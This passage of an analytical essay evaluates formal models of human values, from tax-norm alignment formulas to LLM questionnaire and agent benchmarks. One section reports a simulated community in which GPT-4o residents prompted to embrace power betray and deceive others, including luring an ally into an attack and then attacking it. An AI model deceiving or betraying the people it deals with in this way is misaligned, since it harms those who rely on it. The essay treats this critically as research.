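The preference for a step is the gap before it minus the gap after it. Rosa and Ivan start with a gap of 0.5. The table compares no tax with a norm that anyone with work gives a third of their pay to anyone without it.

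| Norm | Ivan's month | Rosa's coins | Ivan's coins | New gap | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | Works | 120 | 90 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| No tax | No work | 120 | 30 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Tax | Works | 120 | 90 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Tax | No work | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The alignment with equality is 0 without the tax and 0.125 with it. These averages treat Ivan's two months as equally likely. Sierra and colleagues make the same assumption about all steps and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. If Ivan found work nine months out of ten, the tax would raise the alignment only from 0.20 to 0.225.

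The gap at the end of one month is the gap at the start of the next, so the gaps in between cancel out and the total gain along a path is the first gap minus the last. A policy that allows extreme inequality for nine months and removes it in the tenth therefore scores the same as one that removes it immediately. The total also can't exceed 1, so the average over ten months can't exceed 0.1, and norms can be compared fairly only over paths of equal length.

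Sierra and colleagues tested their formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 6 each, and two who defect get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. An incremental tax took 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax took a third of every gain. They sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds.

When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was best aligned with equality as defined by the gap. The flat tax did no better than no tax. This follows from the formula, because taking a third of all gains shrinks both players' totals by the same fraction. (The formula is undefined when both players have nothing, so a programmer has to add a rule for that case.)

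The players' choices did not depend on the taxes, so the test left out one of the main ways norms work. Sierra and colleagues describe norms as incentives. A real tax might lead people to work less or hide their income, and a norm that looks well aligned when agents do not respond to it could then do badly.

The account takes from Schwartz the idea that values are standards and concern desirable goals. It also assumes that societies and individuals rank their values by importance, but its simplest method of combining them is an average that weights them all equally. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same kind of average. The name of a value has no effect on the result. Sierra and colleagues test four functions as versions of "equality", but one of them rewards an agent's own gain regardless of equality, and under that function having no tax sometimes scored best.

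A designer can state directly how far each norm promotes each value instead of simulating paths. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes functions that do this, which researchers often use without formalising them. This is quicker than simulation, but if the designer wrongly believes that a tax reduces inequality, the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

### Searching for the best norms

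Montes and Sierra use a program to search for the norms that most promote a value. Their simulated society has 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. The norms set each wealth quintile's tax rate and share of the proceeds, the chance of catching evaders, and the fine. Unlike Sierra and colleagues, they score only a path's final state. Both methods would rank norms in the same order if they used the gap formula and paths of equal length from the same starting state, because the gaps in between cancel out.

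Equality in this model is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Fairness, which here means that evaders end up poor, is 1 if all evaders are in the poorest fifth at the end and −1 if none are. The program tried many sets of norms, scored each set on 500 sampled paths of ten steps, and kept and recombined the best.

| What the norms were chosen to promote | Equality | Fairness |
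|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting position) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality and fairness, as a combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Whichever of the two is lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Montes and Sierra conclude that equality and fairness are very incompatible under the norms chosen for equality, because fairness is negative. But fairness started at −0.59, so these norms improved it slightly, raising the share of evaders in the poorest fifth from about 20% to 36%.

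The norms chosen for fairness show how a reasonable-sounding definition can have harmful results. The program took about 70% of the wealth of the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tended to be, and gave most of it to the middle groups. It did not rely on catching more evaders or fining them more heavily. Many law-abiding agents became poorer, but this did not affect the fairness score because the definition covered only which wealth groups evaders ended up in.

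Schwartz's idea that pursuing one value can help or hinder another led Montes and Sierra to measure compatibility, which they do in the simulation rather than inferring it from the value circle. The results would be hard to infer from the circle because it describes people's motives, and two values can be compatible as motives even if a particular tax serves only one of them.

### A framework for stating what a value means

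Formulas for alignment presuppose a definition of what each value means in a particular system. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) provide a way to define a value by linking it to more specific values and finally to properties that a program can check. This structure resembles the value trees that modellers use to choose actions, except that a specific value may belong under several broader ones. For instance, equal treatment can come under both equality and social justice.

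The main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered it. That definition did not suit a group supporting older people, who usually can't return the help they get. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

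Each value and property also has an importance from −1 to 1, and the importance of a broader value is the average of the importances below it. To calculate alignment, a program multiplies each property's importance by the degree to which the group's behaviour satisfies it, adds the results and divides by the number of properties. Suppose balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and is half satisfied (0.5), while an even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and is 0.9 satisfied. The alignment is

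(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

This score is easy to misread because the group could score only 0.75 even if it satisfied both properties completely. The formula divides by the number of properties, not by their total importance. Dividing by total importance would give the group 0.63 out of a possible 1.

The printed definition of give and take is also backwards. A member satisfies it by requesting more than they offer, and the score rises with the difference. A programmer who copied the definition would reward the members whom the single mothers wanted to discourage.

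Osman and d'Inverno take their definition of a value and the idea of importance from Schwartz. They extend his scale so that people can oppose a value to different degrees, whereas his survey has only one option for opposition. They want the people affected to name the values, so they do not adopt his list, and they do not use his circle of values in their calculations. They also disagree with Schwartz's claim that values transcend situations, because their groups' understanding of a value changes over time and between settings.

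In the uHelp case, both groups wanted fairness but differed about what it involved, as Schwartz would expect of a broad goal. The framework can represent this difference well because it stores the abstract value separately from the properties that define it in each group.

### Learning whose values to serve

A system that serves many people has to find out what they care about. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) divides this task into identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's priorities, and combining these priorities across people. It argues that questionnaires often produce hypothetical answers that don't match people's behaviour, so the system should also learn from their choices and the reasons they give.

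Choices alone can leave a person's ranking of values very unclear. Suppose a wind farm would improve the protection of nature by 2 points and security by 1, but reduce hedonism by 1 because it spoils a view. If a resident weighs up these effects and votes for it, twice their weight for nature plus their weight for security must exceed their weight for hedonism. The vote rules out none of the six possible rankings of the three values, because even a resident who ranks hedonism first can meet this condition.

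A choice between nature and security would be more informative. If the resident supported a plan that improved nature by 1 point and reduced security by 1, nature would have to rank above security, which would leave three possible rankings. No number of additional votes on wind farms would narrow the rankings this far.

People also make mistakes. A resident who votes against the wind farm may care little about nature, or may care a great deal and wrongly believe that the turbines will kill most of the local birds. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* cites the criticism that a program cannot estimate both people's rationality and their priorities from behaviour alone.

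Researchers are still working on ways to learn priorities automatically, including those of whole societies in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Better algorithms can learn more from people's choices, but they still need choices in which the values conflict.

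Text can help reveal people's values because people often explain their choices, but readers disagree about which values a text expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,079 people to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. After training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts from a pool of about 5,200. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20.

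The language model GPT-4o agreed with people even less, at 0.17. The figure rose to 0.29 after the researchers trained the model further on posts about which people largely agreed, and to 0.33 when they also adjusted the predictions to each person's answers to 25 questions. Epstein and colleagues warn that their measure understates agreement, because many posts express few values and small differences can then change the order a lot. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

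For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A system that learns from labelled text may therefore learn partly about the people who labelled it. The study measured what readers saw in posts, so it doesn't show that a program can recover the writers' own priorities.

### Combining different priorities

Once a system has estimated each person's values, it needs a rule for combining them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* describes a *utilitarian* rule, which stays closest to the majority, and an *egalitarian* rule, which minimises the distance to the person furthest away.

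Suppose nine residents give the protection of nature a weight of 0.2 and one gives it 0.8. The utilitarian rule selects the weight with the smallest total distance from all ten, which is 0.2, so the tenth resident's answer has no effect. The egalitarian rule, which is meant to protect minorities, selects 0.5, halfway between the extremes. But if the tenth resident exaggerates by claiming a weight of 1, the egalitarian result rises to 0.6, while the utilitarian result stays at 0.2.

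If five residents chose 0.2 and five chose 0.8, a compromise of 0.5 would match nobody's choice. In such cases, *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* recommends considering several group priorities instead of one. This works for a news feed, which can differ from user to user, but not for a wind farm, because the town has to make a single decision about whether to build it.

The paper also recommends asking people about the results. If a program finds that one resident's priorities are far from everyone else's, its list of values may lack one she cares about, it may have misread her behaviour, or she may really be unusual. Asking her why she voted as she did could help to show which is true.

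### Agents that explain themselves

Agents with different values can also try to justify their actions to each other. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated 200 agents deciding whether to wear masks in a pandemic. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. When an agent met another, it gave a rationale for its choice, and the other agent accepted the rationale if it would have made the same choice on that basis.

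In one society, agents shared everything they knew about their situation. In a second, they shared the rules behind their decisions. In the third, they shared those rules but left out private facts unrelated to either agent's values. For example, an agent that avoids masks because of eczema might tell a health-minded colleague only that the risk of infection is low. Tzeng and colleagues ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps.

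| Average result | Share everything | Share rules | Share what fits the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept | 0% | about 0% | 25% |

Social experience, which combines an agent's own payoff with the reactions of others, improved only slightly on a scale from −3 to 3, and acceptance also improved only slightly. Tzeng and colleagues report both effects as large because they measured effect size against the variation between runs, which was tiny. The gain in privacy follows fairly directly from telling agents to leave out private facts. More surprisingly, withholding information did not make the rationales less acceptable.

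Part of the improvement came from agents in the third society, who met more disapproval at first and then learned to act against their own goals more often. The simulation also assumes that agents know each other's values, which are difficult to learn about people. It uses neither Schwartz's list of values nor his circle, and each agent cares about only one value, so none has to weigh one value against another.

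### Does describing values justify them?

The main objection to using Schwartz's theory as a standard is that it describes what people care about, which does not settle what a system ought to promote. Schwartz's list includes power, which covers dominance over other people. A system that weighted values by their average importance would give power little weight, but only because most people rank it low. In a firm full of people who ranked power first, the same method would favour dominance.

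Unlike most of the other values, power also can't be satisfied for every agent at once, because agents can all be safe but can't all control one another. A program that simply adds up how well each agent's values are satisfied counts one agent's dominance as a benefit, and may leave out the harm to the dominated agents unless it also counts their self-direction or security.

One reply, *pluralism*, is that people have many values and rank them differently, so a system should leave room for all of them and not maximise any single one. This is a good reason to reject norms like those that Montes and Sierra's program found for fairness, which achieved one aim but left bystanders worse off. But pluralism does not determine how much room the value of power should get. It also needs a moral argument for respecting people's disagreement, because the disagreement itself is only a fact about them.

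Another reply appeals to consent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. People could then decide that a hiring system must ignore a manager's wish for dominance, even if the manager sincerely holds that value. This answers the objection better than averaging does, because the standard gets its authority from an agreement rather than a survey. It doesn't settle who counts as a stakeholder, and some people may agree only because they are in no position to refuse.

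*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of values, and that numerical utilities overlook the possibility that some values have no common scale. This criticism applies directly to Sierra and colleagues' definition of a value as a numerical preference. Perello-Moragues and Noriega openly assume a common scale to make the problem manageable. That assumption is reasonable for comparing taxes in a simulation, but harder to defend when a hospital has to weigh a patient's autonomy against their safety.

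The most modest reply is to use Schwartz's list only as a vocabulary for describing what is at stake in a decision, and to choose by other means what the system should do. Including power is then an advantage, because a group that wants to prevent dominance needs a word for it. This avoids the objection entirely, but the theory then contributes much less to alignment, since its rankings and survey data no longer determine what the system promotes.

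### Basic values or a list for each setting?

Designers can also write a separate list of values for each setting. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* reports that many researchers consider basic values too generic for practical use, and that experts chose them without actively involving the people affected. Osman and d'Inverno's work with a hospital in Barcelona uses four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. A doctor can apply these to a treatment decision more easily than benevolence or self-direction.

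The objection about justification also applies to a local list. A list drawn from the people affected still only describes what they care about, which an institution's list may leave out. Local lists are also not always as participatory as they sound. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* discusses one method in which a small group of experts identified the values by reading what members of the public had written.

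Schwartz's list is more useful for comparing systems in different settings and for noticing what a local list has missed. The uHelp example deals only with fairness. A designer who went through the ten basic values would also consider security, and might ask members how they feel about letting a stranger from the app into their home.

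## What changes when the agents are language models?

A modeller who builds an agent by hand has to specify which actions serve which values, for example by drawing a value tree and deciding how many points each action adds. With a language model, the modeller can instead write in the prompt that the agent values benevolence, and the model infers what that means in each situation. The modeller can also leave values out of the prompt, so that the agent acts on whatever priorities the model acquired in training.

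This makes the agents much more flexible. An agent in Anna's position could read the office emails, notice that her colleague is still on probation, and treat that as a reason to speak to him privately. A value tree would cover this only if the modeller had thought of it. But nobody can inspect the link between value and action. The model can give a reason for its choice when asked, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. A sentence in a prompt also has no scale, so the modeller cannot use it to set the importance of benevolence at 70 instead of 90.

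### Do models rank values as people do?

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). They also used the Schwartz items from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questions for testing language models. When GPT-4o was given no instructions about values, its PVQ answers put the values in this order, from most to least important: self-direction, benevolence, universalism, security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. The same values make up the top three, middle four and bottom three in Schwartz and Bardi's averages for people.

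The match is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o learned from so much human writing that it may just be reproducing the usual order of the values. The match also covers only the ranking of the values, not their circular arrangement. Comparing each model's scores on the two sets of questions shows that the ranking also depends on the questionnaire.

| Model | Rank correlation between the two orders | Largest change in rank |
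|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | Several values, by two places |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | Self-direction, from 1st to 6th |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.33 | Benevolence, from 3rd to 10th |

Groups of people rank the values in much the same order on different questionnaires. Comparing a single model with a group is slightly unfair, since averaging over many people removes much of the noise. Still, benevolence ranks high in Mistral Medium 3's answers to one questionnaire and last in its answers to the other, so a modeller would draw opposite conclusions about that value depending on which one they used.

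Wording also matters when models choose between values directly. In the working paper *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) tested eight models in March and April 2026. Each model wrote a dilemma between two of Schwartz's values in a given professional field and then picked a side. It did this five times for each set of conditions, with a new story each time. All five choices agreed in only 57% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

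Most of the inconsistency came from changes in the story rather than from random choice. When Lee repeated some scenarios three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 92% to 99% of the time. Even a model that sided with its usual value nine times out of ten would choose that value in all five stories only about 59% of the time. Lee varied which value appeared as option A, so a preference for the first option should not favour any value overall, though it could make individual answers less consistent.

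Universalism won most often in four of the eight models and security in the other four. Benevolence came third in seven models. Security may have ranked high partly because the professional fields included medicine, law and defence.

### Does the circle appear?

Schwartz's circle of values comes from differences between people. Asking one model the same questions three times is more like asking one person three times than surveying three people. Researchers therefore need another source of variation, such as the prompt, the setting or the model.

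Zhang and colleagues prompted each model to embrace or reject one value at a time and checked whether the related values moved as human correlations would predict. If a model embraces benevolence, for example, its power score should fall. The share of related values that moved in the expected direction was between 0.47 and 0.51 for every model on both sets of questions.

Values that moved up or down at random would score about 0.5, yet Zhang and colleagues call these scores high. The result is more surprising because some prompts mention opposing values. The prompt for rejecting self-direction, for instance, describes someone who puts obedience and tradition first. The measure is crude, since it counts a value that does not move as a failure, and the predictions come from centred scores while the published changes are in raw scores. So the result doesn't rule out that the models' values follow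 Schwartz's circle, but it gives no evidence that they do.

Lee's data look more favourable. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 chose each value when that value was one of the two options, across all seven fields and in defence alone.

| Basic value, in order around the circle | All fields | Defence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 92.2% | 96.5% | +4.3 |
| Benevolence | 70.9% | 75.2% | +4.3 |
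| Conformity | 43.8% | 60.0% | +16.2 |
| Tradition | 45.4% | 49.3% | +3.9 |
| Security | 77.7% | 84.4% | +6.7 |
| Power | 5.3% | 11.9% | +6.6 |
| Achievement | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0.0 |
| Hedonism | 28.2% | 17.7% | −10.5 |
| Stimulation | 32.3% | 22.1% | −10.2 |
| Self-direction | 64.3% | 43.7% | −20.6 |

If conformity and tradition count as one position, with an average change of about +10, the changes form almost exactly the single peak and single trough that Schwartz predicts. Only hedonism and stimulation are out of order, by 0.3 points. The same model's choices in healthcare fit this pattern less well. Hedonism, stimulation and self-direction rose, while security and conformity fell. However, tradition also rose, even though it lies opposite stimulation.

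Comparing the eight models also gives the circle some support. In defence, models that chose power more often tended to choose universalism less often, with a correlation of about −0.90. Choosing one value means not choosing another, which makes some negative correlation inevitable, but with ten values this effect is small, as it is for centred scores. However, eight models is a very small sample, and their makers trained them on similar kinds of text.

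The models' choices therefore show some of the broad oppositions, at least in some settings. The most likely reason is that human writers associate defence with order and obedience more than with self-expression. Each model wrote its own dilemmas, so it may also have written defence stories with a stronger case for security. Its choices would then reflect a change in the situation rather than in its priorities.

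### A community that has to feed itself

Zhang and colleagues also studied what happens to a whole community when its members' values change. Their simulated community usually starts with 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o. Each resident owns seven to nine units of resources and needs about one unit a day to survive. The residents remember the last three days and exchange messages. They can choose to work at one of three factories, look for information, create a new resident, or do nothing. They can also give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack each other.

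A factory with *n* workers produces

maximum output × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))),

which its workers share equally. Six workers achieve half the maximum and 12 achieve about 86%. The three factories together can produce at most 25 units a day, barely enough for the starting population. If the factories had equal capacity and the residents spread out evenly, each worker would earn only about 0.67 units and slowly starve. The residents therefore have to coordinate, for example by merging factories, or some of them will die.

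An attacker wins with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how many more units it owns than its victim. It has a 50% chance against an equally rich victim and an 88% chance with a lead of two units. If the attack succeeds, the attacker takes everything the victim owns and the victim disappears from the community. If it fails, the attacker loses nothing. These rules make violence far more attractive than it would be in a society with police or with victims who fight back.

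The researchers used short texts generated by GPT-4o to make residents embrace or reject each value. The text for rejecting benevolence describes someone who acts "with indifference toward others' needs" and focuses on their own advantage. On the six-point PVQ, embracing benevolence raised GPT-4o's score for it only from 5.5 to 5.9, because it was already high, while rejecting it lowered the score to 1.2. So if removing benevolence affected the community much more than adding it, that would not mean the community was more sensitive to losing benevolence than to gaining it.

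When every resident received the same text, rejecting benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Embracing power or stimulation kept the population low for a long time. Rejecting tradition made it boom briefly before settling. Embracing or rejecting conformity made hardly any difference.

The researchers then estimated how large a loss the community could survive. Its population tends to return to a high, stable level unless it falls below a lower threshold, in which case it tends to die out. The table shows the gap between these two levels when half the residents received the text. The runs started with 3 to 33 residents.

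| Text given to half the residents | Gap in number of residents |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |

Both embracing and rejecting power did harm. In the logs, residents who rejected power insisted so strongly on equality that they had little reason to expand production or the population. Residents who embraced tradition kept to the people they knew and were slow to accept newcomers. Neither effect follows directly from the prompts, so the simulation could have turned out otherwise.

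Again, whether a value looks beneficial depends on the measure. Embracing tradition limited population growth but raised the equality of resources from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is complete equality, and slightly increased cooperation relative to betrayal. Embracing benevolence improved stability and cooperation but lowered output per resident from 1.3 to 1.2 units a day. Embracing power increased output per resident but lowered the score for cooperation relative to betrayal from 0.9 to 0.7 and reduced the share of residents who could reach each other through messages from 0.95 to 0.80.

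Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of residents with each text in steps of 25 percentage points, and report sudden changes at certain levels. The exact levels are unreliable because the abrupt change for benevolence is reported at about 25% in one passage and about 50% in another, and each level had only three runs, with 15 initial residents. It is safer to conclude that adding more such residents had an uneven effect than that a community collapses once a quarter of its members stop caring about others.

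### Betrayal and its causes

GPT-5 read the logs of these simulations and counted instances of seven kinds of behaviour, including cooperation, betrayal and deception. The share of residents who embraced power correlated at 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. The share who rejected power correlated at −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. In one log, a resident who embraced power invited another to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacked the resident it had invited.

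Embracing power also correlated with more cooperation (0.67), which would make sense if many alliances serve to attack somebody else. The correlation between benevolence and sycophancy was 0.79. The researchers checked 30 of the log extracts that GPT-5 had labelled and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 and the model behind the residents may share biases.

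Although the residents received no instructions to betray or deceive anyone, a text about disregarding other people's wellbeing comes close to such an instruction when attacking them is free and profitable. A useful comparison would be a community whose prompts told residents to be selfish without describing a value. If that community behaved the same way, Schwartz's theory would have contributed little beyond ten topics for the prompts.

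The circle does not explain the outcomes well, and a modeller who knew the effect of one value could not have used the circle to predict the effects of its neighbours. Benevolence helped the community, while conformity, next to it, made little difference and tradition did harm. Security, on the other side of tradition, helped, but power, next to security, did harm. Stimulation also did harm, although it lies opposite tradition. Schwartz's single peak and trough describe correlations across individuals, so a community of identical agents need not show that pattern.

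Benevolence had the same effects in a community of 100 residents, and the main patterns also appeared when Mistral Medium 3 replaced GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues call their community a stress test and warn against applying the results to richer societies or ones with stronger institutions.

### Do stated values match acts?

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show the same values when they act as when they answer questions. They built 394 software environments in which an agent can look up and change information, and wrote 4,335 tasks that each set two values in conflict. The task description does not mention the conflict, which emerges only as the agent works.

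Each task comes with two model solutions, one favouring each value. Another language model compares the agent's steps with a list of signs for each value and scores each sign 0, 1 or 2. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules. The value with the higher weighted score wins the task, and the researchers turn these wins into a ranking by giving each value *v* a strength θ such that

probability that *v* beats *u* = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ).

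If security has a strength of 3 and benevolence a strength of 1, the agent should favour security in three out of four conflicts between them. This method ranks the values by importance but does not use Schwartz's circle, so it treats a conflict between neighbouring values like one between opposites. The researchers also removed pairs of values whose meanings overlapped, which may have excluded some neighbours.

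The main comparison covered 14 models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their priorities were very similar. On the tasks based on Schwartz's values, security ranked in the top three for ten of the models, and universalism and self-direction also tended to rank high. Benevolence, conformity and hedonism tended to rank near the bottom.

This is very different from GPT-4o's questionnaire answers and from Lee's dilemmas, in which benevolence did well. The models and materials differ, so the contrast is weak evidence on its own. But Dong and colleagues also gave four models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and found that the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. A model's stated values are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do as an agent.

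The theorem offered in support of this adds little. According to it, a model has the same values as an agent and as a respondent exactly when both ways of testing it produce the same distribution of results. This is close to a definition, and only the experiment can show whether the distributions differ.

The models may report their values accurately and still show this difference. Software tasks offer many chances to protect data or follow a safe procedure but few to care for a friend, so security may be more relevant to those tasks. People's values also predict their behaviour only weakly to moderately. To separate these explanations, researchers would need tasks in which benevolence is as relevant as security and as easy to act on.

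An agent's values can also depend on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls how it takes each step. Dong and colleagues tested four harnesses and report that the harnesses changed the agents' values in ways that depended on the model. Instructions that they added as "skills" had an even stronger effect. A modeller who tests a model in one harness and then runs a simulation in another should therefore measure its values again.

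### Ten weights that sum to one

Some designers keep the values outside the language model. In *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, published in September 2026, an agent's values are ten weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The value score of an action *a* is

γ(*a*) × Σ *w*ₖ δₖ(*a*),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of value *k*, δₖ(*a*) is how well the action satisfies that value, from 0 to 1, and γ(*a*) is a penalty factor for actions such as greed. A program adds scores for rules, beliefs about other agents and fairness, and picks the action with the highest total.

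This formula keeps almost none of the circle's structure. If a programmer swapped the labels of benevolence and security throughout, every agent would behave as before. Because δ cannot be negative, an action cannot harm a value. Dominating someone satisfies power and at worst does nothing for benevolence. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, but this constraint doesn't determine which ones.

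The proposal also includes a way to learn another agent's weights from its behaviour with Bayes' rule,

P(weights | acts) ∝ P(acts | weights) × P(weights).

In an invented example, half of all agents are power-seekers, who give power a weight of 0.5, and the rest give it 0.1. Each agent divides the remaining weight equally among the other nine values. Power-seekers bully others in 80% of encounters, and the rest do so in 20%. After seeing an agent bully someone once, an observer should raise the probability that it is a power-seeker from 50% to 80%. The expected weight of benevolence then falls from about 0.078 to 0.064, which makes sense. But the expected weight of achievement, which is next to power on the circle, falls by the same amount.

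Basing P(weights), the observer's starting assumption, on the scores of real survey respondents would solve this. Evidence that an agent cares about power would then lower the estimate for benevolence more than the estimate for achievement, so the estimates would reflect where the values sit on the circle.

However, the published tests show little about the value weights. The decision program ran 50 times, with ten proposed actions and five settings, including one that strongly favoured power and one that strongly favoured benevolence. It chose sustainable harvesting every time because, according to the paper, several actions, including waiting, tied for the highest score and harvesting came first in the list.

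The published value scores suggest a further problem, which is that no choice of weights may be able to make an agent prefer greed on the basis of its values. In the setting that favoured power, gathering all resources greedily scored 0.58 and negotiating a cooperative pact scored 2.92. In the setting that favoured benevolence, the scores were 0.51 and 2.56. The greedy action scored about a fifth as much as the pact in all five settings, as one would expect if both actions satisfied the values equally and the greedy action's score was then reduced by a fixed proportion.

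The paper's sample characters do not follow the definition either. Samuel's weights, for example, add up to 6.64, with benevolence at 0.98 and power at 0.89. A person can value both highly, but across the eight characters the centred scores for power and benevolence have a positive correlation of about 0.55. Eight characters are too few to show a general pattern, but nothing in the formula would produce the opposition that Schwartz found.

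### Are the scores more than role-play?

A language model has no body, so its hedonism score cannot express a bodily need the way a person's does in Schwartz's theory. It is also unclear what the model compares itself with when a question asks how much a person who enjoys life is like it. Different questionnaires give conflicting results, which adds to the doubt that these scores measure lasting goals in a model.

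A modeller who only wants to simulate people can reply that this hardly matters, because the agents only have to act as people with certain values would, whether or not the model has goals of its own. This answers the objection about needs, but the modeller must then show that the agents behave like people whose values researchers have measured. The study of the simulated community did not include such a comparison.

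Prompted values may also be mere role-play. Zhang and colleagues accept that their prompts produce temporary tendencies rather than lasting alignment, and that changing one value may change others. Role-play can still have real consequences for someone who runs a system of agents, since an agent playing a ruthless trader could lose a client's money. It also makes such agents less reliable as stand-ins for people, because agents playing a role exaggerate it. GPT-4o scored between 1.1 and 1.3 on the PVQ for every value it was told to reject and about 6 for every value it was told to embrace. Few people are that extreme, and communities in which everyone is extreme in the same way are even rarer. Prompts that describe a respondent's whole set of priorities, including the middling ones, might produce more lifelike agents.

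The role-play objection is weaker against the results of Lee and of Dong and colleagues, because their main tests did not assign values to the models. These results reflect priorities the models acquired in training, though the task's wording and the harness still influence them.

These findings may not hold for later models. The simulated community used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a check on a Mistral model from 2025. Lee mostly used the smaller and cheaper versions of models available in spring 2026, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong and colleagues included larger ones, and their 14 models had similar priorities, which is some reason to expect the same of the next generation. There is less reason to expect later models to respond similarly to prompts, or the simulated community to collapse at the same share of uncaring residents. A modeller who switches to a newer model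 can easily repeat the questionnaires, but would also have to rerun part of the simulation, since the questionnaires alone do not predict how the agents will act.
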